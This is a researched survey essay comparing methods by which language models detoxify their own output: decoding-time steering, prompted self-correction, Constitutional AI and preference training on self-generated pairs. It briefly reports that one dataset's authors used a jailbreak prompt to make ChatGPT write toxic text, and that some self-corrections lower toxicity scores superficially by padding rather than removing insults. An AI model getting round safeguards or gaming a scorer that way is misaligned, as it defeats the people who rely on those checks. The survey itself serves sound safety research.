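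RAD kept working, perhaps because its rewards can differ more than SASA's scaled margins. If one word has a reward of 0.9 and another has 0.1, $\beta$ = 100 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{80}$. SASA's scaled margins sum to one, so the differences between them are tiny when many candidates have similar margins.

At a temperature of 1, the GPT2-Large result is close to the 0.433 that Ko and colleagues measured at the same $\beta$, and the perplexity is almost identical. But SASA barely helped Qwen3-4B even at that temperature, so low temperature doesn't fully explain the weak results, and the original gains may not carry over to every model.

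### Whose judgement SASA uses

MIT's *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language* presents SASA as a way for models to moderate their own language, and compares it to the internal guide people develop as they grow up. The comparison fits only part of the method. The representation of toxicity is the model's own in the sense that a flat boundary could not separate toxic from non-toxic comments unless the model's vectors already distinguished them.

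SASA's toxicity judgement comes from the people who rated the comments, and RAD's reward model was trained on the same ratings. The two methods therefore apply much the same outside judgement and differ mainly in which network processes the text. Ko and colleagues also point out that a developer can replace the toxicity labels with labels for another attribute, such as faithfulness to facts. SASA would then steer towards that attribute, regardless of what the model has learned about toxicity.

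SASA might need far fewer labels than it used. IBM's *SASA*, a demonstration of the released code, builds a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text for the smallest GPT-2 from only 70 non-toxic and 30 toxic comments. But it shows only one steered continuation and gives no toxicity scores. A hundred comments are also too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for the model's 768-dimensional vectors.

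### Why the instruction-tuned model improved more

Ko and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the challenging subset. SASA lowered its expected maximum toxicity by 68%, from 0.727 to 0.234, and its toxicity probability from 89.2% to 17.1%. For the base model Llama-2-7B, expected maximum toxicity fell by 51%. Ko and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions and avoid harm makes its vectors more informative about toxicity, so the boundary works better.

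A simpler explanation is that an instruction-tuned model more often has a polite word among its likely next words, which would help any method that reweights them. Comparing against RAD is one way to tell the two explanations apart, because RAD does not use the writing model's vectors.

| Reduction in expected maximum toxicity | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| RAD, β = 300 | 37% | 44% |
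| SASA, β = 100 | 39% | 61% |

Switching from Llama-2 to the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 improved RAD's result by 7 percentage points and SASA's by 22. RAD also improved, so better candidates may explain some of the improvement, but SASA's larger gain supports Ko and colleagues' explanation. Llama-3.1 is also newer than Llama-2, so the difference may not come from instruction tuning. If it does, SASA benefits from a second source of outside judgement, the human feedback used in that training.

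### DSCD: contrasting a model's layers

*DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for toxicity in the differences between a model's layers. A model normally predicts the next word from its last layer's vector alone. Applying the same prediction step to an earlier layer's vector shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

Detoxification with self-constrained decoding (DSCD) uses four layers:

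- The output layer $E$ is the last one.
- The "toxic layer" $T$ is the one where the vectors for a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question differ most.
- The "safety layer" $S$ is the one whose predictions differ most from those of the toxic layer.
- The "hallucination layer" $H$ is the one whose predictions differ most from those of the output layer.

The program chooses $S$ and $H$ afresh for every word. It then combines the layers' probabilities $q$ into an estimate of what a toxic text would say next, and divides the output layer's probability by that estimate:

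$$\tilde{P}(w) \propto \frac{q_E(w)}{q_H(w) - q_S(w) + q_T(w)}$$

Only words with at least a tenth of the top word's probability remain candidates. Suppose an insult and a harmless word both have a probability of 0.20 at the output layer. The insult has 0.30 at the toxic layer, 0.05 at the safety layer and 0.02 at the hallucination layer, so its ratio is 0.20 / (0.30 − 0.05 + 0.02) = 0.74. The harmless word has 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02 at the same layers, so its ratio is 0.20 / (0.05 − 0.04 + 0.02) = 6.7, which makes it nine times as likely as the insult. The denominator becomes negative if a word's probability at the safety layer exceeds the sum of its probabilities at the other two, and the formula then makes no sense as a probability.

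Finding the toxic layer for each question requires both a safe and an unsafe answer to that question, which a deployed system wouldn't have. A faster version fixes the layer in advance, for example at layer 28 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat.

Dong and colleagues tested DSCD on SafeEdit, a set of harmful questions combined with jailbreaks. The percentages are shares of safe answers, so they measure safety more broadly than toxicity. They are averaged over five versions of the test. A RoBERTa classifier judged all the answers, and GPT-4o judged a smaller set.

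| Model | Untreated, RoBERTa | DSCD, RoBERTa | Untreated, GPT-4o | DSCD, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 57.5% | 65.9% | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2-7B-instruct | 42.1% | 57.9% | 36.7% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.3% | 51.3% | not tested | not tested |

The gains shrink to 3–5 points when GPT-4o is the judge. Dong and colleagues say that RoBERTa only detects whether certain tokens appear and doesn't assess what the answer means, so the smaller gains are probably more realistic. These gains are uncertain, though, because many of the GPT-4o percentages are based on only 35 or 49 answers per version of the test.

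Results on other sets of harmful questions were mixed. DSCD raised Mistral's share of safe answers, as classified by RoBERTa, from 72.6% to 85.9% on HarmfulQA but lowered it from 62.4% to 45.5% on DangerousQA.

A reversal test also casts doubt on the layers' names. When Dong and colleagues reversed the signs in the denominator for Llama-2-7B-chat, which should make the answers more harmful, the average share of safe answers fell only from 57.5% to 56.5%. The reversed method scored about two points better than the original on three of the five versions of the test and far worse on the other two. As with self-debiasing, some of the benefit may come from disturbing the model's predictions in almost any way.

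The choice of toxic layer may also have little to do with toxicity. Vectors usually grow longer from layer to layer in such models, so the difference between any two answers tends to be largest near the last layer. DSCD uses very little outside information, since the safe and unsafe examples determine only which layer to use. But it is less clear than with SASA that the method is reading a judgement about toxicity.

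### TIDE: searching for a less toxic version of the prompt

Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TIDE, shifts the embeddings of the prompt (the vectors that represent its tokens when they enter the model) rather than changing the model's layers or word probabilities.

The program first generates a continuation and has Perspective score it. It then adds small random shifts to the prompt's embeddings, generates a continuation from each shifted version, and scores these too. If $\Phi(X)$ is the score of the continuation from embeddings $X$, it estimates the direction in which toxicity rises as

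$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Each $U_i$ is a random shift, and $\mu$ sets its size. The vector $g$ points towards shifts that raise the score and away from shifts that lower it. The program moves the embeddings a fixed distance opposite to $g$ and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5 or it has done ten rounds. It uses 8 or 16 random shifts per round, depending on the model.

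When Saglam and Kalogerias converted the shifted embeddings back into words, they always recovered the original prompt.

On the challenging subset at a temperature of 0.1, TIDE lowered expected maximum toxicity to between 0.144 and 0.184 on the four models. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell to 6.0% for Llama 3.1-8B and to 0.3% or less for the others. These shares alone are weak evidence that the method works, because the program keeps searching until Perspective's score falls below the same threshold that defines a toxic continuation.

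To check for this, Saglam and Kalogerias scored the same texts with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that the search did not use. They compared TIDE with RAD at the RAD setting whose perplexity was closest to TIDE's.

| Average maximum toxicity, scored by Detoxify | TIDE | RAD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.091 | 0.237 |

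TIDE was still ahead, so it does more than exploit quirks in Perspective's scoring, but its lead was negligible on two of the models. It was also slower, averaging 9.0 seconds per prompt on Llama 3.1-8B, compared with 1.0 for RAD.

A simpler method would generate many ordinary continuations and keep the one that Perspective scores as least toxic. TIDE's baselines did not include this method, although TIDE scores about 29 continuations per prompt on GPT2-Large, which is enough for a serious comparison. The ordinary continuations would be nearly identical at a temperature of 0.1, which favours TIDE. They would vary much more at a temperature of 1, where TIDE needs about 160 scored continuations per prompt.

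The method uses no training or learning, as stated in its title, but it is not self-detoxification, because every toxicity judgement comes from Perspective. The model only supplies the text to be scored. Other scorers can replace Perspective, and one will have to once Perspective closes.

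## Asking the model for a verdict: how well models detect toxicity and correct themselves when prompted

The most direct way to use a model's own judgement is to ask it whether a text is toxic and tell it to write a less toxic one. This needs no access to probabilities or activations, so it also works with models available only through an online service. But the model has to be able to both recognise toxic text and correct it.

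### Finding toxic words and judging whole texts

*CMD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could find the toxic part of a sentence opening and, separately, whether they could rewrite the opening without it. Each task gave the model four worked examples and then a toxic prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective supplied the correct answers for the first task.

| Model | Toxic segments found | Toxicity score after rewriting |
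|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 3.8% | 0.58 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 12.5% | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 13.1% | 0.49 |
| Perspective, for comparison | 100% (by definition) | 0.18 |

The models missed nearly all the toxic segments, and their rewrites still scored around the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5. Tang and colleagues conclude that open models can't detoxify text themselves without further training. However, the worked examples may have made the rewriting harder. One of them removed a swear word and the words around it, leaving the incomplete sentence "Thus the fan insects will prove to be".

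Zhang and colleagues got very different results with an easier question. They asked models to label each of 10,000 ToxiGen texts 1 if it was toxic and 0 if it was not.

| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Toxic texts missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 53.2% | 0% | 0.734 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.4% | 0.7% | 0.764 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 19.5% | 0% | 0.902 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.7% | 9.5% | 0.929 |
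| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.7% | 4.1% | 0.961 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.1% | 0% | 0.995 |

AUC normally measures how well a detector ranks toxic texts above harmless ones. Here each value is the average of the model's accuracy on toxic texts and its accuracy on harmless ones, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.5.

The base model scored 0.734 because it flagged more than half of the harmless texts as toxic, though it caught all the toxic ones. Instruction tuning mainly removed these false alarms. Llama-2-7B-chat still raised them, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that it called almost any text biased.

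The difference in tasks probably explains more of the gap between the two studies' results than the difference in models. Mistral-7B-Instruct found only 13.1% of the toxic segments, even though it was instruction-tuned. The base version of Llama-2 found an eighth of the segments in one study, while the chat version missed almost none of the toxic texts in the other. Picking out the exact words that Perspective flags as toxic is harder than judging a whole text. Some of the ToxiGen texts also contain several hostile statements about the same group, which gives a model more than one chance to detect the toxicity. Nobody ran the same model on both tasks, so the studies can't show how much each difference contributed.

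Near-perfect detection also doesn't carry over to every kind of text. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 10,000 tweets from ImplicitHate, a collection that human annotators labelled for indirect hate speech. The model's AUC was 0.689, compared with 0.929 on ToxiGen's machine-written text. They did not report this test for the larger models, which might do better.

### Why recognition doesn't prevent toxic output

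Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made almost no mistakes when detecting toxicity in ToxiGen, but when it continued 4,000 prompts from the same collection, 39.5% of its continuations scored as toxic. Some of these prompts were harmless, so the share was presumably higher for hostile prompts.

A model can produce text that it would judge toxic if asked, because ordinary text generation doesn't include that judgement. The model only predicts what comes next. In one published case, the text already contained two contemptuous remarks about Native Americans, and the most likely continuation was another. Zhang and colleagues also had the models continue a text rather than reply to a user, and training for polite conversation may have less influence on that task.

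The models could avoid most of this toxicity when instructed to. In a further test with 3,000 toxic ToxiGen prompts, Zhang and colleagues instructed four models to reason about how to respond safely before writing, and only 0.07% to 1.25% of the outputs scored as toxic. Without the instruction, the models had toxic ratios of 34% to 40%, though on a different selection of prompts.

### Moral self-correction

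In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tested models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. All the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes answers that people prefer more likely. The researchers posed each question in three ways: alone, with a request to avoid bias, and with the same request plus a prompt to reason first about how to avoid it. "Self-correction" here means following an instruction given in advance, because the models were never shown a first answer to fix.

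None of their three tests measured toxicity. The largest was BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a grandfather and a grandson trying to book a cab and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. A bias score of 1 means every answer follows the stereotype, and 0 means no bias in either direction. Without an instruction, the larger models scored about 0.20. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the request to avoid bias cut the score by 43%, and reasoning first cut it by 84%.

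Ganguli and colleagues largely ruled out the possibility that models improved on such questions just by answering "can't be determined" whenever the prompt contained the word "bias". They also tested versions of the questions that do contain the answer, and the models kept answering those correctly under all three conditions.

In another test, the models filled in pronouns for people in various occupations. Depending on the instruction, their choices were either independent of real employment statistics or matched them almost perfectly. In the third test, a law professor asked whether to admit a student. The largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. When told to ignore race and to reason first, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student, so the instruction overcorrected the bias instead of removing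 it.

Ganguli and colleagues found that this ability emerges at 22 billion parameters. On BBQ the threshold is hard to interpret, because smaller models had no measured bias to correct. They scored about 0 even without an instruction, as would a model that guesses at random between the two people. The pronoun test is better evidence, because models of every size followed gender statistics to a similar degree without an instruction, and only those with at least 22 billion parameters did so less when asked.

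*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) reported moral self-correction in a safety-trained model with 3.8 billion parameters, which is below the earlier threshold. The ability seems to depend on following instructions well, which much smaller models could do by 2024.

*Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of prompting GPT-3.5 Turbo to reduce its own bias, using 15,556 of the ambiguous BBQ questions. In one, the model explained which answers relied on invalid assumptions before it answered. In the other, it answered and was then told to remove bias from its answer. The last column below can be calculated from the other two with the bias score formula.

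| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Bias score | Correct answers | Wrong answers that follow the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.136 | 69.8% | 73% |
| Explanation first | 0.045 | 83.8% | 64% |
| Answer, then removal of bias | 0.023 | 82.1% | 56% |

Asking for a second answer gave the lowest bias score, although the model made slightly more mistakes than when it explained first. Its mistakes were split more evenly between the two groups, which lowers the score. The second request corrected a wrong answer in 19.5% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 4.5%. Some new errors are to be expected, since "remove bias from your answer" implies that the answer was biased. Gallegos and colleagues used only questions whose right answer is "can't be determined", so unlike Ganguli and colleagues, they can't rule out that the model just became more cautious.

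### Rewriting toxic text

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent test for toxicity in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Six small models completed 500 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, then revised their text four times, each time with an instruction to produce a clear, respectful and non-toxic version without hate speech, personal attacks or profanity. The toxicity figures are averages from two open-source classifiers, so they are not comparable with Perspective scores.

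| Model | Toxicity, first version | After one revision | After four | Perplexity, first version | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B-Exp | 0.633 | 0.364 | 0.311 | 15.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 16.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.573 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 18.4 | 27.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.046 | 21.9 | 35.0 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 0.222 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 22.1 | 18.1 |
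| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.238 | 0.105 | 0.078 | 25.4 | 23.1 |

Toxicity fell by 51% to 83%, and the first revision accounted for more than four-fifths of the drop in every model. Perplexity rose for four of the six models, but Llama-3.1-8B's fluency ratings of the texts did not fall. Perplexity may have risen because a careful rewrite of a violent sentence is less predictable than the original.

These gains are large for a method that needs only a prompt, and the models supplied most of the judgement themselves. When Lee and colleagues left out the sentence that forbids hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, most of the models did almost as well. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 0.304 after four revisions without that sentence, compared with 0.218 with it. The published scores don't include a control in which the models revise their text for an unrelated reason, such as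 brevity. Such a control would have been useful because random letters had produced half of self-debiasing's effect.

When Zhang and colleagues had models rewrite text that the models themselves had flagged as toxic, the figures were even lower: at most 0.02% of the rewrites scored as toxic. But the models did not rewrite text they had failed to flag, so this figure measures how well they rewrite, not how much toxicity they catch.

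A low toxicity score also doesn't guarantee that the harmful idea is gone. The rewriting prompt included an instruction to keep the core meaning, and one of its examples turned a remark that some students are lazy into the suggestion that they "may benefit from additional motivation and support". The new version is kinder but still implies that the students are unmotivated. A similar rewrite of a slur on an ethnic group could keep the stereotype and still get a low score.

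Feedback from a larger model can help a model correct itself. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), Mistral-7B revised its completions over five rounds. With only a general instruction, its average toxicity fell from 0.053 to 0.043. When a larger model from DeepSeek commented on each version, it fell to 0.022, about three times the reduction. Letting Mistral reason before each revision made no difference without the comments and gave a slightly worse result with them (0.029).

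The gain from Mistral's own judgement is much smaller in this test than in Lee and colleagues' test. They had selected toxic openings, while the starting score of 0.053 in this test suggests that most of the text was already harmless and left little to correct.

### Is the correction superficial?

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, argue that the model finds a shortcut to a better score without recognising what is wrong with its text. They had Mistral-7B revise completions of RealToxicityPrompts for up to ten rounds and read the results for 300 prompts. In 87% of cases the revisions followed a similar pattern, in which the model tended to keep the toxic phrase and add harmless text after it. In their example, a goalkeeper is suspended for calling the opposing team "a bunch of cowards". The later versions repeat the insult and add that many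 people found it insensitive and that the goalkeeper apologised.

This would lower a toxicity score, because the same insult now appears in a longer and milder text. It is a fair criticism of the method, although the example is a news report about an insult, where context is arguably a better remedy than deletion. Lee and colleagues give an example that doesn't fit the pattern. When asked to revise a description of a brutal assault, the model kept the punch from the prompt but turned the attacker's kick into a panicked kick by the victim.

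Liu, Mao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the Jigsaw comments to obtain a direction for toxicity, then measured how closely the model's activations aligned with it. Their scale runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means no relation and lower values mean less toxicity. From layer 23 onwards, self-correction lowered the score only from about 1.03 to 0.98. They take this small shift as a sign that the toxicity remains in the model's representations.

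There are two problems with this inference. First, a model revising an insult has that insult in its input and must represent it to change it, so we shouldn't expect the signs of toxicity to disappear. Second, in a related experiment on bias, Liu, Mao and colleagues put the correct answer into the instruction. The model then answered every question correctly, but its activations still showed much of the bias. Since this can happen even when every answer is correct, checking activations for remaining bias or toxicity can't distinguish a superficial correction from a real one.

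Liu, Qi and colleagues tried to measure directly whether a model can recognise which text is less toxic. They randomly picked two of a model's versions of the same text and asked the model which was less toxic. Mistral-7B chose correctly less often than it had succeeded in reducing toxicity, which suggests that it can make a text less toxic without recognising the improvement. But the average toxicity was around 0.05, so many of these pairs must have been almost equally harmless, and a human reader might not have done much better. A fairer test would use only pairs that clearly differ in toxicity.

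The main reply comes from Lee and colleagues, who measured how the activations change instead of where they end up. For each layer they averaged the activations $h$ over the words of the first version and of the revised one, and took the difference:

$$\ell = \bar{h}(\text{revised}) - \bar{h}(\text{first})$$

They compared this shift with a steering vector computed from 4,000 non-toxic and 4,000 toxic prompts, using much the same method as DeStein. The two pointed in similar directions, far more so than random vectors. A request to be more concise produced a shift that matched the steering vector less closely, and a request to make the text toxic produced a shift in the opposite direction. The match also held when they computed the steering vector from the Jigsaw comments.

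An invented example shows how both groups' numbers could be right. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, the second representing toxicity, and self-correction moves them from (100, 3) to (100, −2). On Liu, Mao and colleagues' scale, the score falls from 1.03 to 0.98, which looks negligible because the first number is so much larger than the second. But the change in activations is (0, −5), which points exactly away from toxicity.

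Lee and colleagues then checked whether the shift affects what the model writes. They averaged it over 200 other prompts and added the average to the activations of a model that had not been asked to revise anything. With the best layer and strength, this reduced toxicity more than the written instruction did in all six models. The comparison favours the added shift, since they picked the best of many settings for it and did not do the same for the instruction. Still, the result is good evidence that the shift helps cause the milder text.

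Self-correction affects the model's internal representation of toxicity, but the effect seems to last only as long as the instruction does. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Zephyr-7B revised its text for ten rounds, and its toxicity levelled off after about six. When the researchers inserted an instruction to be immoral at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activations immediately became much more toxic, regardless of the earlier instructions. Lee and colleagues found the same effect in the output. When they told Qwen2.5-7B to make harmless text offensive, toxicity rose from 0.017 to 0.778 in a single revision.

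## Training a model on its own judgements: from constitutional AI to Self-Reflective Detoxification (2026)

Developers can make the effect of self-correction last by training the model on its own corrections, or on its own judgements of which of two texts is better. The trained model also needs no extra run or revision each time somebody uses it.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used both kinds of training to make Anthropic's models less harmful. They aimed to reduce other harms as well as toxicity, such as advice on hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The "constitution" is a short list of principles they wrote, 16 for each of two stages.

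Bai and colleagues started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating both steps until each answer had been revised four times. They then fine-tuned a base model on all the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

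In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model chose the less harmful one. Bai and colleagues listed the answers as options A and B and compared the probabilities the feedback model gave the two letters, much as self-diagnosis compares "Yes" and "No". They trained a preference model on these choices to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The feedback model made all the comparisons for harmlessness, but people made those for helpfulness.

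The researchers measured success by having crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose between their replies, rather than by using a toxicity scorer. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. After the first stage, the model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. After the second stage, it was less harmful than both.

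The comparison with human feedback was not quite fair. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model trained on human feedback had learned from judgements collected before this rule, which had probably rewarded evasive replies. On another measure, a predicted harmfulness score from 0 to 4, both models became steadily less harmful during training.

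The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful. For large models, leaving out the criticism made hardly any difference. Too much reinforcement learning also led to overly harsh replies and stock phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* states that the model received no human data on harmlessness. This is true of the preference labels, but people wrote the principles and worked examples, and the model that produced the revisions had already learned from human feedback.

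### CMD: training with borrowed judgement

Tang and colleagues found that open models missed nearly all the toxic segments in a prompt, so their method, CMD, uses outside tools to make the training data. A small network trained on the Jigsaw comments finds the toxic segments, and another model replaces them with harmless text. The model being detoxified then writes several continuations of the cleaned prompt, and Perspective picks the least toxic. The model learns to write out the whole process, from finding the toxic segments to continuing the cleaned text, and after training it doesn't need the outside tools.

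Tang and colleagues report that this method cut toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts from 31.1% to 5.5% for GPT2-XL and from 29.8% to 4.3% for Llama-2-7B, and that perplexity fell too. The trained GPT2-XL also found 92.7% of toxic segments, up from 3.8%. So a weak model can learn to detect toxicity, but here it learned the judgement of Perspective and the Jigsaw annotators.

### Direct preference optimization

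Later methods often use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced to avoid both the separate preference model and reinforcement learning. The usual goal of such training is to maximise a reward $r$ while staying close to the original model, $P_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$, the best solution is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

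This is the form of SASA's rule, applied to whole texts instead of single words and with $1/\beta$ in place of $\beta$. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A standard model of preferences assumes that people prefer text $y_w$ to text $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both texts, so it cancels, and the reward no longer has to be known. Training a model $P_\theta$ to give the observed preferences a high probability means minimising

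$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. In words, the loss falls when the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the original model as the starting point.

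The loss on any pair starts at 0.69, because both ratios are 1 and $\sigma(0)$ = 0.5. Suppose that $\beta$ = 0.1 and that training doubles the probability of a polite rewrite and halves that of the toxic original. The difference inside $\sigma$ is then 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly influence the next update more than pairs it already separates well. The loss depends only on the difference, so it can also fall when both texts become less likely, as long as the probability of the toxic one falls by a larger factor.

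### How Self-Reflective Detoxification makes its pairs

Zhang and colleagues wanted to build pairs without human labels or a second model. Their method, Self-Reflective Detoxification (SRD), first has the model continue 8,000 ToxiGen prompts and flag any toxic expressions in its own output. The words it flags most often form its signal list, which is usually 50 words long. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top five are "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible". Two other models have "not" in their top five because the program counts every word in a flagged phrase, such as "are not capable of being civilized".

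The model then continues a new set of prompts, and a program compares each new word with the list:

1. If the word is not on the list, the model writes the next word.
2. If it is, the program asks the model whether the text so far contains toxic, harmful or offensive content, and the model answers "Yes" or "No".
3. If the answer is "Yes", the model rewrites the text. The program stores the toxic and rewritten versions as a pair, and the model continues from the rewrite.

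The list saves computation, since asking the question after every word would be very slow. Even so, 3,000 prompts took 6.5 hours with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one high-end graphics processor. The list also limits what the model can catch, because the model is never asked about a hostile sentence that contains no listed word. With a five-word list, 6,000 prompts produced 514 pairs for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 4,621 with a 50-word list.

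Finally, Zhang and colleagues train the model on these pairs by DPO, with the rewrite as the preferred text.

This is close to full self-detoxification, because the model generates the toxic text, judges it and corrects it. The method still relies on some outside judgement, since the researchers wrote three examples for the rewriting prompt and all four models had already been instruction-tuned. Zhang and colleagues chose these models because they already detected toxicity well, and say that models without this ability may not benefit.

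### Results on ToxiGen

Zhang and colleagues trained each model on pairs from 20,000 ToxiGen prompts and tested it on another 4,000. For comparison, they trained the same models on two existing sets of pairs, ParaDetox and DetoxLLM. The table gives the toxic ratios, as scored by Perspective.

| Model | Untrained | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | SRD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
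| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

SRD cut the toxic ratio by 44% to 76% and beat both other sets on every model. However, those two sets were made for a different purpose. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) built ParaDetox to train systems that clean up users' comments. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite toxic sentences, for instance by changing "this moron" to "this person", and collected rewrites for 12,610 sentences. The workers changed little of each sentence, and could skip one if removing the offence would change its meaning.

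That rule leaves out much of what ToxiGen tests. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built ToxiGen by having GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half of the statements are toxic, and 98.2% of the full set contain no slurs or swearing. The toxic ones are usually offensive because of what they claim, so swapping a word can't fix them.

The DetoxLLM pairs are also rewrites of online comments, but Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) had ChatGPT write the missing half of each pair. They used a jailbreak prompt to get toxic versions of harmless comments, and filtered the results with six toxicity classifiers. They kept texts that can't be detoxified without changing the meaning, which may be why their pairs did better than ParaDetox on three of the four models.

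SRD also had the advantage of training on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. The comparison would have been fairer if ChatGPT or crowdworkers had rewritten the models' own continuations of ToxiGen prompts.

The training settings also differed. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, was ten times higher for SRD than for ParaDetox on three of the models. This can't fully explain SRD's advantage, because on Llama-3-8B SRD had the lowest learning rate of the three sets and still did clearly better. But it may explain why SRD helped some models more than others. SRD's reductions of 44%, 49%, 63% and 76% rise in the same order as its learning rates, from 0.0000007 for Llama-3-8B to 0.000005 for Llama-3.2-3B, though with four models this could be a coincidence.

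Skill at detection doesn't explain the differences. Llama-3.2-3B was the worst of the four at detecting toxicity in ToxiGen and improved the most.

### The worst outputs, fluency and knowledge

| Model | Average of 50 most toxic scores, untrained | With SRD | Perplexity, untrained | With SRD | MMLU, untrained | With SRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.900 | 0.785 | 1.85 | 4.44 | 47.5% | 47.6% |
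| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.891 | 0.817 | 2.77 | 3.26 | 46.0% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.864 | 0.666 | 5.38 | 4.84 | 35.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.894 | 0.769 | 2.11 | 4.82 | 60.5% | 63.2% |

SRD makes toxic outputs rarer but doesn't eliminate extreme ones. The most toxic output still scored above 0.90 for every model. One output in 4,000 is weak evidence about a model, but the 50 most toxic also remained well above the threshold of 0.5. Even Llama-3.2-3B, with a toxic output ratio of 8.0%, produced about 320 toxic outputs out of 4,000.

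Perplexity rose for three of the four models, and more than doubled for two, but the text may not have got worse. A perplexity of 1.85 before training is suspiciously low, and might come from repetition, since ToxiGen prompts are lists of similar statements that a model can easily copy or vary. Human ratings of fluency would have shown whether the text got worse, but Zhang and colleagues relied on perplexity.

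Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose slightly or stayed level, whereas training on the DetoxLLM pairs lowered Qwen's score to 57.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's own text does less damage because it brings in no outside information. The 4-point gain for Llama-3.2-3B is unlikely to reflect new knowledge, since the model's own pairs contain none. Training may have changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model gained a point and another lost one.

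### Other ways to make the data

Zhang and colleagues also compared SRD's data with CMD's by giving both methods the same 6,000 prompts and training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the results. The toxic ratio fell from 26.8% to 14.4% with CMD's data and to 11.4% with SRD's. The untrained model's ratio was 33.7% in the main test, so these figures can only be compared with each other. The result is encouraging for self-judgement because CMD had the advantage that Perspective, which scored the test, had also helped choose its training text. But the comparison tests the data more than CMD as a whole, which teaches a model to clean the prompt before continuing it.

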